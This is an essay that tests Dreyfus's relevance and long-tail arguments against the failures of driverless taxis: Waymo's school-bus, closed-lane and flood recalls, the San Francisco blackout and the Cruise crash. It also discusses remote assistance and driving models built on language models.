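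These cars had detected the bus and begun to respond to it correctly, so better cameras would not have helped. They then gave priority to not blocking the bus, which makes sense in other contexts, such as when a city bus is trying to pull out. But a school bus with its arm out isn't trying to go anywhere, so a car that waits for it can't be holding it up. Anyone who understands why the bus has stopped knows this without having to weigh waiting against getting out of the way.

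One could also read the fault as a false belief. The new prediction method may have wrongly indicated that the bus was about to move off, in which case clearing its path made some sense. But the car should have stayed put because of the stop arm, whatever the prediction. Waymo addressed this second problem with new software that no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying put for a school bus with its lights flashing.

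Waymo's engineers ran into something like the narrow frame problem themselves. They didn't foresee that changing one part of the software would cause an existing feature to alter how the cars behaved around school buses, which it had not done before. People also find it hard to check everything a change might affect when they are changing a large program rather than a classroom they know well.

NHTSA later found that the fix had not ended the incidents. On November 6, 2026, it opened a further inquiry, a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA identified a large number of incidents, "a majority" of them after November 17, 2025. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in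 Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026.

A majority of incidents coming after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the last car got the new software. Nearly a year then passed before NHTSA opened its query, including about 40 weeks of school. If the agency counted incidents up to the query and few of them predate the faulty release, an even split would mean that the weekly rate fell by about three-quarters after the fix. If nine in ten came afterwards, the rate would have doubled. The fleet also grew during the year, so the later rate per car was lower than either figure suggests. It is also unclear whether the later incidents have the same cause, which the query is meant to establish.

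### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had trouble with closed freeway lanes for much of 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) contains the company's account of the spring incidents. For the autumn, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) both draw on the documents for a later recall, 26E086.

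| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again; installed new software from June 16 to 29 |
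| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Entered closed lanes | Updated the software on November 6 to "reduce exposure" to closed lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | Entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway driving throughout the country, after California's ban |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, but California's freeway ban took effect on November 11, two days after the last of them. Rivers quotes a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, who called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department cited three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another that had tried to get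 past a police car holding back traffic. The following week Waymo said it had halted freeway driving across the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). On November 19 it filed recall 26E086, which had no remedy yet, and a separate recall about officers directing traffic by hand.

The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole fleet. Rivers gives this number for the fifth and sixth generations together, and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, cites the NHTSA filing for it. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the number in the official report on the June recall, which covered only the fifth-generation system.

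How far these incidents bear on relevance depends on why the cars entered the lanes. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. They may have failed to detect the signs at all, which would be a failure of perception and would not support Dreyfus. The Bay Area incidents are more interesting because Waymo said the software was "inappropriately prioritizing" getting away from other hazards, "and/or" had not recognised the roadworks. If a car registers that cones close a lane but swerves between them to get away from a slow truck, it makes the same kind of mistake as the cars at the school buses. It makes a different mistake if it registers each cone but misses that together they mean the lane is closed. It is unclear from Waymo's explanation how many of the seven cars made each mistake. The official description of the autumn defect, which Wilkins quotes as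 "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, is no clearer.

The number of entries is also higher than the number of separate misjudgements. All 13 spring entries happened on three days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so we may learn little more from the seven entries on May 18 than from one.

### A regress of patches or ordinary debugging

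A follower of Dreyfus could see the regress in this history. Waymo's rule about keeping clear of priority vehicles turned out to need an exception for school buses with their arms out. That exception will need exceptions too, since the car should go if a bus has broken down with its arm stuck out and a police officer is waving traffic past. On the freeway, the June software was meant to rank construction zones "more appropriately" against other hazards, but no fixed ranking is right in every situation. If a truck is about to hit the car from behind, an empty coned-off lane may be the best place to go.

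An engineer would say that this is ordinary debugging. Every large program has faults, people fix them one at a time, and some fixes fail. A long list of faults in a spreadsheet program doesn't show that computers can't do accounts.

If Waymo is debugging, its cars should fail at a smaller share of the closures and school buses they meet, even if the failures never quite stop. If it is in a regress of patches, each fix would be right in most contexts and cause the next failure in a context where it is wrong. The failures would then change in kind without becoming much rarer, because there is no end to the contexts.

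The freeway incidents fit the regress less well than they first seem to. Waymo's cars went into closed lanes in April and, after several rounds of fixes, did so again in November. The simplest explanation is that the fixes didn't work well enough. The incidents would support the regress only if the June update had caused some new mistake, such as braking hard in fast traffic because of a single stray cone, and none of the accounts of the autumn incidents mentions one.

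The school-bus fault fits much better, since two reasonable priorities conflicted in a context the engineers hadn't foreseen. But it is one case, and events since the fix could support either explanation until NHTSA establishes the causes.

People outside Waymo also can't work out whether the failures are becoming rarer. At its usual pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the company would have driven some 22 million miles between October 1 and November 9. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in that period, or about once every two million miles. But most of those miles were probably on city streets, so the failure rate depends on how many closed freeway lanes the cars encountered. Eleven failures in 50 closures would be a terrible record, while 11 in 50,000 would be rather good. Anyone using the incidents as evidence for or against Dreyfus needs to know the number of closures.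 The California regulator could act without it, because a car that enters a closed lane endangers the workers there however many other closures the cars have respected.

### Relevance without rules

The best reply to the regress is to deny premise 2, that a program can recognise a context only by applying a rule to some of the facts. A network trained on recorded driving has no list of relevance rules. It computes a path from all its inputs together, and how much a cone affects the path can depend on everything else in view. It doesn't retrieve a fact and then check whether it is relevant, so Horgan and Tienson's difficulty doesn't arise either. The teacher in Dreyfus's classroom responds to a change only if such changes have mattered in the past, and training makes a network respond in roughly the same way.

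This seems to deserve more weight than the regress, at least as an answer to the claim that computers can't handle relevance at all. But it doesn't show that a trained network will weigh things correctly in a context unlike any in its training, and the network will produce a path there anyway. It also may not describe Waymo's cars very well. Waymo told NHTSA that it had designed the software to include features for not impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that people helped set the priorities, though the ranking could have come from code, training or both. If training produced the ranking, the engineers could not correct it by editing one line of code. They would have to retrain the network, and the new examples might shift other priorities as well. Freeman believed that something similar happens in brains, where each new smell an animal learns slightly changes its response to all the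 others.

Wheeler offers a different reply. He first divides the problem in two: how a system acts appropriately within a context, and how it copes when contexts change and nobody can list them all beforehand.

He thinks special-purpose mechanisms are enough for action within a context. A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer to the song vibrates more strongly, and she turns towards that side. The two nerve cells connecting her ears to her movements respond properly only to the rhythm of her own species' song, so other sounds don't set her walking. The biologist and roboticist Barbara Webb built a robot that works this way. Neither the cricket nor the robot has to decide which sounds are relevant, because the context is built into the mechanism.

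Wheeler's other example is closer to driving. Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built a robot that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles, using motion detectors modelled on a fly's eye. As it moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions in which it has detected obstacles, combines this with the direction of the light, and picks the clear heading closest to the light. The map represents obstacles only as regions to steer away from, without recording their shapes or absolute positions.

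Dreyfus objected that any system that uses representations faces the relevance problem, because it must find the right ones to use. Wheeler answered that this robot doesn't have to look for them, since its map exists only for the next movement and contains only what that movement requires. He seems to be right about the robot. Much of a driverless car's ordinary work, such as keeping its distance from the car in front, could use equally narrow mechanisms. Waymo's low rate of rear-ending other vehicles shows how well a car can do within a familiar context.

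Switching between contexts is harder, and Wheeler admits that his account so far doesn't explain how special-purpose mechanisms alone could do it. He suggests a network whose parts continually alter one another's roles. In one design, called a GasNet, the simulated nerve cells also release a simulated gas that spreads and changes how the cells around them respond. Researchers have used artificial evolution to produce GasNets that steer robots in simple tasks, such as heading for a target. Wheeler concedes that the evidence is "far from decisive", and finding a target in a laboratory doesn't require a robot to notice a change of context, such as a road becoming a building site.

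His division is more useful here than his mechanism, because Waymo's recalls cluster at points where the context changes. A bus in traffic stops to let children off, or an open freeway becomes a work zone, and the car continues with something that was appropriate a few seconds earlier. A recall over flooding involved the same problem. A car on a fast road might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane it had detected, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

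Waymo's June remedy for closed lanes dealt with the change of context in two ways. The new software slowed a car when it detected that the car might be in a construction zone. Recognising the context is then a separate step, and Dreyfus could ask again which facts the car should use to do it. Waymo also improved how it identifies construction zones that road authorities have planned. A car that gets this information beforehand doesn't have to recognise the change for itself, but the information doesn't help with cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago.

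### How people misjudge priorities

People also get relevance wrong. Someone who drives the same route every day may go straight through a new red light because nothing at that junction has ever mattered before. Dreyfus's account of the classroom explains this error, since past experience makes some things stand out and hides others. But because it can hide things that matter, he went too far in suggesting that the problem doesn't arise for involved people.

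Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before it decided on the recall. If they do it more often than Waymo's cars, the cars are safer around school buses. But we learn little about understanding by comparing the rates, because people probably pass for different reasons than the cars do, such as being in a hurry or looking at something else. Hardly anyone passes a school bus to get out of its way. A driver who passes because she is impatient usually knows what the stop arm means and, if asked afterwards, can say what she should have done.

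People who stray into a closed lane also tend to notice. A tired driver may miss the signs and go between the cones, but she then sees the empty lane, the cones continuing beside her and the machines ahead, so she slows down and looks for a way out. In the spring, Waymo's cars drove through construction zones "at speed", according to NHTSA's report on the June recall. Claims Journal reports that Waymo said the November recall concerned cars that may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Some of them may have had no gap to leave through, which could also happen to a person. Still, continuing is better evidence of poor understanding than entering is. A car can enter because its sensors missed one sign, but the longer it drives in the lane, the more evidence there is that the lane is closed.

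## Unusual situations, restricted operating areas and human help

Roadworks and school buses are everyday sights, so Waymo's engineers knew their cars would meet them. Drivers also meet things that few people would think to prepare for, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a loose horse. Engineers call these situations the long tail of driving. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they are common.

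### How rare events add up

Suppose there are a thousand kinds of unusual event, and each kind happens to a car once in ten million miles on average. Together, they happen about once every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year then meets about one unusual event a year, but any particular kind only once in a thousand years on average. In fifty years she meets about fifty events, nearly all of different kinds, so she has to handle almost every one without having met it before.

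A fleet gets far more practice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's cars drove over four million miles a week in February 2026. At that rate they would meet about 400 unusual events a week, and each kind about once every two and a half weeks. But preparing the cars for a hundred of the thousand kinds would cover only a tenth of the events.

In reality some kinds are much rarer than others, which makes the end of the job harder. Suppose instead that the commonest kind happens once in a million miles, the second commonest once in two million, and the kth commonest once in k million. The number of events per million miles from the first n kinds is then

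1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

In this example, which uses invented rates, the first hundred kinds of event together occur about 5.2 times per million miles. The next 900 kinds add 2.3 events, and the 9,000 after those add another 2.3. For each further improvement of the same size, developers must therefore handle ten times as many kinds of event as for the last one. Nobody knows the true rates.

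The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands. The growing number of glitches fits the idea that many new situations remain, but it isn't evidence that the cars are getting worse, because cars that drive twice as many miles meet twice as many unusual events.

### Microworlds and Bar-Hillel's warning

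The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave a similar warning in 1960 about machine translation, a field he had worked in. Researchers had quickly solved a large number of problems, and many people concluded that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel thought these were the easiest problems and that the few remaining ones were very hard. Dreyfus quoted him in *What Computers Can't Do* and again in the 1992 edition. Dreyfus later used Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as the first step on a path that leads to the goal.

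Dreyfus also had a reason to think early successes in AI would be misleading. Researchers hoped to build more microworlds like SHRDLU's world of blocks, then enlarge and join them until they covered ordinary life. Dreyfus replied that the small worlds people live in, such as business or the theatre, make sense only to someone who already knows her way around the everyday world. They aren't self-contained like microworlds, so he argued that no collection of microworlds would add up to the everyday world.

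Driving is one of these small worlds. A driver who sees children in costumes on October 31 expects them to run across the road from house to house, although Halloween has nothing to do with traffic. If Dreyfus was right, a system that knew only about lanes, lights and vehicles would do well on most days but fail when it needed to understand something from outside driving.

Edgar Daylight, a historian of computing who posts as egdaylight, applied both arguments to self-driving cars around 2016. He reworded Bar-Hillel's passage to describe self-driving software instead of translation, and predicted that someone would publish the new version as a verdict on the field in a few decades. He had not yet found an advocate of the cars who answered Dreyfus. He thought developers were adding a rule for each awkward case and would never cover them all. He wanted them to test the cars only in well-delimited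 areas for the rest of the century.

A reader of the post objected that engineers can add examples to the training data instead of adding rules, and that the model then has to grow much more slowly than the number of examples. This is a good reply to the idea of an endless list. A network that has learned to avoid a mattress may also avoid a sofa, so it has fewer kinds of object to learn separately than people can name. Daylight answered that networks had trouble with unusual cases too, and quoted a newspaper article on how they could not predict that a glass teetering on the edge of a table would fall and spill. Models trained on images and text can now do this easily.

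The later history of translation is also a problem for Dreyfus. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine could never reliably translate "the box was in the pen", because it would need to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Machines trained on enormous amounts of text now translate such sentences routinely. Bar-Hillel was right that the remaining problems were much harder than the solved ones, and his warning held for half a century, but he was wrong to think that machines could not solve them.

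### Whether an operating area is a microworld

Daylight's well-delimited areas sound like a driverless taxi's operational design domain. If such a domain is a microworld, Dreyfus would have expected driverless taxis to succeed there, and we can learn little from their success about driving in general.

Restricted operating areas are less restricted than the name suggests. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026) describes the operating domain that California approved in November 2025. The domain covers all types of road, including rural roads and car parks, at all speed limits, at all hours and in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. A map shows where the cars may go. Waymo can narrow these limits at any time.

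None of this limits what other people do in the operating area. SHRDLU's blocks moved only when the program moved them, and nobody else could enter their world. On a San Francisco street, people can do whatever people do in streets, regardless of what the car does. The operating area is therefore not a microworld in Dreyfus's sense, because its designers could not have fixed everything relevant in advance.

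When a self-driving car relies on a detailed map, its operating area partly resembles a microworld, because people have already determined where the lanes run and which traffic light controls which lane. The map makes ordinary driving easier, but it is least useful when the street no longer matches it.

Another difference is that a chess program never has to deal with anything outside chess, whereas a car can end up outside its domain just because it starts to snow. It can then come to a safe stop, but only if it recognises the new conditions or someone warns it. Restricting the car to certain weather therefore doesn't completely remove its need to understand the weather.

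Microworld programs also failed to extend to new settings, whereas Waymo's service has expanded to 15 cities. The company told the California regulator that its technology was highly transferable to new places, though it validates the technology in each one before starting driverless operation. The expansion is real evidence against Dreyfus's charge. But a new city mostly contains familiar things, such as lanes, junctions and cyclists, so it is a weaker test than an event unlike anything the cars have met, even in a city where they have driven for years.

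### The San Francisco blackout

A car can fail at such an event in several ways. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) use a standard division of situation awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. They compare two streets where a car perceives the same amount of free space ahead. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other runs past a school as lessons end, with a bus waiting opposite, so children may come out between the parked cars. The car can tell the two apart only by comprehending the situation, and Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still better at this. They add that it can even matter whether it is a holiday.

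On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But under a cautious protocol from the early days of the service, a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it should go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

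A queue like this can build up suddenly. Suppose seventy people each take thirty seconds to answer a request, so they answer 140 a minute. Waits stay short if 130 requests arrive each minute, but if 200 arrive, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a car joining it waits over four minutes. These rates are invented, but they show how a precaution that works in a small outage can fail in a large one.

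The cars seem to have lacked the knowledge that one power cut explained all the dark lights. They could tell that the lights were out, they had the right rule for a dark junction, and there is no sign that they mispredicted other drivers. After passing two or three dark lights, a person realises that the power is out and expects the next one to be dark as well, so she has no reason to ask about it. Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross more decisively. This probably works, but it gives the cars the conclusion instead of enabling them to draw it from the lights they have passed.

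The protocol was also partly to blame, because a human chauffeur whose employer required a phone call at every broken traffic light would have got stuck too.

Understanding a single junction was not always enough. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Police officers were also directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and Rivers reports that Waymo's cars have sometimes failed to stay stopped for such signals.

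Long-tail calculations are misleading here because they treat unusual events as happening one at a time. A power cut affects every car in a district at once. Some human drivers hesitate and others find a way through, but cars running the same software may all hesitate. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions a similar breakdown in China, where at least a hundred of Baidu's taxis stopped abruptly in traffic.

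Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might cut the phone network as well as the power. A Waymo that loses its connection is designed to find somewhere to pull over. This is sensible for one car, but might not be for several hundred in streets that fire engines need.

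### Flooded roads

On the night of April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and kept going. The flood pulled it into a waterway. Another Waymo got caught in high water in the city about two weeks earlier, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

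The car slowed down for the water, so its sensors had worked at least in part. They may not have measured the depth, which is also hard for a person to judge, especially at night. Slowing down is the right response to a large puddle, where the risk is skidding or splashing, but it doesn't help much in a flood, which can carry away a slow car as easily as a fast one. Someone who knew what floods do to cars, and wasn't sure of the depth, would have stopped. This looks more like a failure of comprehension than of sensing or prediction.

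A more charitable interpretation is that the software represented a flood correctly but gave it too low a probability. That would be a calibration error, which a cautious engineer could fix by changing a threshold. Waymo hasn't published enough to show which interpretation is right.

As a first remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls on the same day to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It did not change how the cars respond to water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May. Dreyfus might have expected designers to preserve a microworld this way, by moving its boundary to exclude whatever the program couldn't handle.

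On May 20 the boundary failed to keep an empty Waymo from driving into a flooded road in Atlanta, where it sat for about an hour. Waymo said the roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo uses those alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet. Transport officials close roads after similar delays, so the car had no warning and had to judge the road for itself. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that five cities were affected that week, while Semafor put the number at six a few days later.

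A storm also disrupted Waymo's service in San Francisco in November 2026. Waymo tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused its whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. on November 18. By then, one car was blocking traffic at a flooded junction on Oak Street and another had broken down on Bayshore Boulevard, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams.

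It is much harder to say what went wrong this time. A car that stops at the edge of deep water and blocks the street may have recognized the danger but had nowhere to go. A car that stalls in the water has probably repeated the San Antonio mistake, unless the water rose around it. The published accounts don't distinguish these cases, so the storm is poor evidence about whether the cars understood their situation.

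Five days later the company stopped the service before the next storm arrived. City officials had asked everyone to avoid unnecessary travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), so the pause alone doesn't show that the cars are worse than people. But an experienced driver knows when not to drive. A human taxi driver makes that judgement herself, while Waymo's staff make it for the cars.

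### The Cruise crash

An older case shows more clearly how a car can misunderstand an event it is part of. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

When Cruise recalled its software that November, it said the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Clearing the lane is usually the right response to a minor knock from another vehicle. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, later reported that the software had briefly detected the woman's legs as the car came to a stop, but had not classified or tracked them.

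Sensing therefore explains only part of the failure. The car had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead, then registered an impact, and then lost track of her. A person could work out from this where she must be without seeing under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. The software had the information it needed but didn't combine it to work out what had just happened.

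The dragging had little to do with predicting where other road users would go. As at Tempe, a reasonable rule became dangerous because the software discarded information it had about a pedestrian a moment earlier.

### How remote assistance works

If a car can't work out what is going on, a person may be able to tell it. Waymo described the procedure in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. In an ambiguous situation, the car sends a request, and a dispatching system assigns it to an available agent trained for that type of question. The agent usually answers within seconds, but Waymo wrote that the car settles the "vast majority" of requests itself before the answer arrives. The car can also reject the advice. In one example, it delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

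In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. They didn't watch the cars continuously. Waymo had a tool that let an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at two miles an hour, but had never used it outside training. Tesla told the senator that its staff may, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only give information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure.

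*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies Markey asked declined to say how often people help their vehicles. California's later figures provide part of the answer. At one stop for help every 200 miles, there would be fifty stops for every unusual event in the first example above. Unless unusual events are far more common than that example assumes, most of these stops must have been for fairly ordinary difficulties.

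The human time involved is too small for people to be secretly driving the cars. The California stops come to about 73 an hour across the state, so if each took a full minute, two people could handle the average load.

But time is a poor measure of what the people contribute. A learner might drive for an hour and need her instructor for only ten seconds, when she has no idea what a policeman wants, and those ten seconds could be the part that needed the most understanding. The content of the help matters more than its length. At the dark traffic lights, a Waymo already had the right answer and requested confirmation. May Mobility, a smaller company, wrote to Markey that its staff approve moves the vehicle proposes when these fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. In both cases the person gives permission, much as an employer might, and the car may already have all the know-how it needs.

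For other requests, the person does supply something the car lacks. When they tell the car whether a road is closed, or give it a path around an obstacle because it can't find one, they are doing some of the understanding. The car still follows the path itself, constantly making small corrections for other traffic. This evidence suggests that the car has much of the know-how of driving but relies on people hundreds of miles away for some of the situational understanding.

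A mistake by a remote agent makes this division clearer. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo relied on incorrect information from an agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The companies had all assured the senator that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. But it requests help interpreting something when its own software can't do so confidently, so it has much less to check the answer against.

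The car also has to detect when it needs human help. Waymo's cars requested help too often during the blackout. The car in San Antonio drove into the water, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that it requested help first. Dreyfus doubted that a network could tell when its training no longer applied. A system that requests help at all shows some of this ability, but, as with people, the ability is least reliable when the system is confident and wrong.

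### Learning from rare events

Supporters of the cars can reply that a fleet needs to make each mistake only once. After one Waymo drives into a flood, engineers can change the software of every car within days or weeks, whereas when a person does it, only that driver learns from it. In the example of a thousand equally rare kinds of situation, a fleet driving four million miles a week would meet nearly all of them within a year. No human driver could get that much experience in several lifetimes.

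The reply is strong for events that resemble each other and are easy to label. If a car hesitates at a new type of temporary traffic light, engineers can collect recordings, train the network on them and test the result. The reply is weaker where the lesson isn't obvious. After San Antonio, the whole fleet learned within a day to avoid certain roads in heavy rain, but a month later another car drove into water in Atlanta. Someone has to decide what an incident is an example of before the fleet can learn from it, and that takes some of the understanding Dreyfus described.

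Developers can create rare events in simulation instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. To record a thousand examples of something that happens once in ten million miles, a fleet would have to drive ten billion miles, which would take Waymo about 48 years at four million miles a week. In simulation, engineers can take one recording, vary details such as the depth of water on the road, the speed of the car and the time of day, and might run the software through a thousand versions overnight. They can also add a mattress to a recording of an empty road.

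Simulation makes up for the rarity of events that somebody has thought of. It helps less with other rare events, since a simulation contains only what its designers included or what was in the data behind it. Waymo's cars could already handle a dark traffic light, which is easy to simulate. To find the fault that appeared in the blackout, engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars, the queue of requests and the people answering them. They could have done so, but only if they had thought of the company's own staff as part of the traffic situation.

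Simulators can also be unrealistic. One that models shallow water correctly may be wrong about a current that lifts a car, or about what people do in a flood, such as abandoning their cars or wading out to wave traffic back.

### How people cope with the unfamiliar

Human drivers also fail in unusual situations. Waymo blamed the gridlock during the blackout mostly on the number of dead traffic lights, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Americans drive into floodwater often enough that the National Weather Service has a slogan against it, "Turn Around Don't Drown". So it would be unfair to treat each stranded robotaxi as proof of a gap between machines and people.

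The stranded cars also don't show how the fleet usually copes. If an unusual event really happened every 10,000 miles, Waymo's cars would have met about 27,000 of them in the 271.3 million miles of its safety comparison, and they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over that distance. They must have got through the great majority of these events without hurting anyone, though perhaps often by stopping. A system that was helpless outside a microworld would be unlikely to manage that.

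Still, the two records come from very different amounts of practice. The driver in the example meets about fifty unusual events in her life, and almost every one is new to her. If she handles most of them tolerably well, she must be relying on what she knows from outside driving, such as that water is heavy and that a person who has fallen out of sight is still there. The cars' overall record can't show whether they do anything similar, because it combines the fleet's first encounter with a kind of event and its five-hundredth.

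Companies could separate the two. For each new kind of event in their records, they could count how often the cars responded sensibly before any engineer had trained or programmed them for it, and how often they did so without human help. No company has published either count. A low figure that rose only after each fix would support Dreyfus and Daylight, even if the crash rate kept falling. A high figure would mean that the cars were applying what they had learned to situations nobody had prepared them for, which a microworld program could not do.

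## Cars that reason about unfamiliar scenes with language models

The Dreyfus brothers accepted that beginners reason from facts and rules, and that so does "the expert facing an unfamiliar situation", such as a good driver who meets something entirely new. They denied only that experts normally calculate. So when a car drives into a flood, we have little reason to deny that it has skill, because a person wouldn't get through such an event by skilled coping either. We have more reason to doubt the car's common sense, which a person relies on when she stops to think.

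The brothers, though, held that common sense is itself know-how, built up by handling everyday things, rather than a stock of facts. Children play with water for years and collect thousands of cases of how it behaves. The brothers also distinguished the calculative rationality of a novice, who applies rules to facts, from the deliberative rationality of an expert, who stops to check her view of the situation. A driver deliberates as an expert does if she assumes that a police car ahead is rushing to an emergency, then wonders whether it is holding her back on purpose.

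Developers have tried to give cars a similar ability by building driving systems on language models, networks trained on vast amounts of human writing and, more recently, images.

### From images and words to a path

Waymo's research model EMMA was an early example. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted Google's Gemini model to take in camera images. All other inputs, such as the car's recent positions and an instruction to turn left, were written as text. The model's output was also text, giving coordinates for where the car should be over the next few seconds. It could also produce a rationale that described the scene, the objects that might matter and what they were doing, and stated a decision. According to Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024), this reasoning improved planning by 6.7%. But EMMA could not use lidar or radar, and it needed more computing power than conventional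 driving software.

A year later, in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia described a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces both verbal reasoning and driving actions. Two front cameras supply images from the last two seconds. An encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, the units a language model processes (in text, words or parts of words). The language model takes in these tokens and the car's recent motion and writes a sentence or two giving a decision and its cause, such as nudging right to avoid construction barriers. A smaller network then starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a path, using what the language model computed from the images and words. The path is 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the acceleration and curvature for a tenth of a second. A conventional controller steers and brakes to follow the path.

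Nvidia trained the model on data drawn from 80,000 hours of driving, recorded in more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. It then used 700,000 video clips with written reasons for the driver's decisions. The people who labelled clips first saw only the two seconds before a decision and identified what mattered in them. They then saw what the driver did next. The clips were shown in this order so that labellers couldn't explain a decision by something that hadn't happened yet. People checked or wrote roughly a tenth of the labels, and a language model produced the rest.

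To measure the benefit, Nvidia compared versions of a small model trained to produce a path alone, a path with named manoeuvres such as "steer left", or a path with reasons. Each version proposed six paths. The table gives the average distance between the best of the six and the path the human driver took over the next six seconds.

| What the model produced | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
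|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.83 m | 0.99 m |
| Path and named manoeuvres | 0.82 m | 0.93 m |
| Path and reasons | 0.79 m | 0.87 m |

Giving reasons reduced the error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and by about an eighth in difficult ones, as one would expect if thinking helps most in unfamiliar situations. However, about half of the improvement in difficult scenes came from naming manoeuvres without giving reasons. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model that gave reasons left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for the model that gave none. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Nvidia also drove a test car through city streets without anyone having to intervene, but did not report how far it went.

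These figures measure the value of producing reasons, not of general knowledge. All three versions started from the same pretrained model, so the one that produced only a path had been trained on as much human writing as the others.

The more recent *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a narrower role. It adds a small vision-language model and ready-made skills, such as passing an obstacle, to existing driving models. The language model assesses the scene at every fifth control step, while the rest of the system acts at every step. On 220 simulated routes, these additions raised one driving model's success rate from 75% to 93%. On a separate set of routes that the researchers had not used in development, its driving score rose from 25 to 52.

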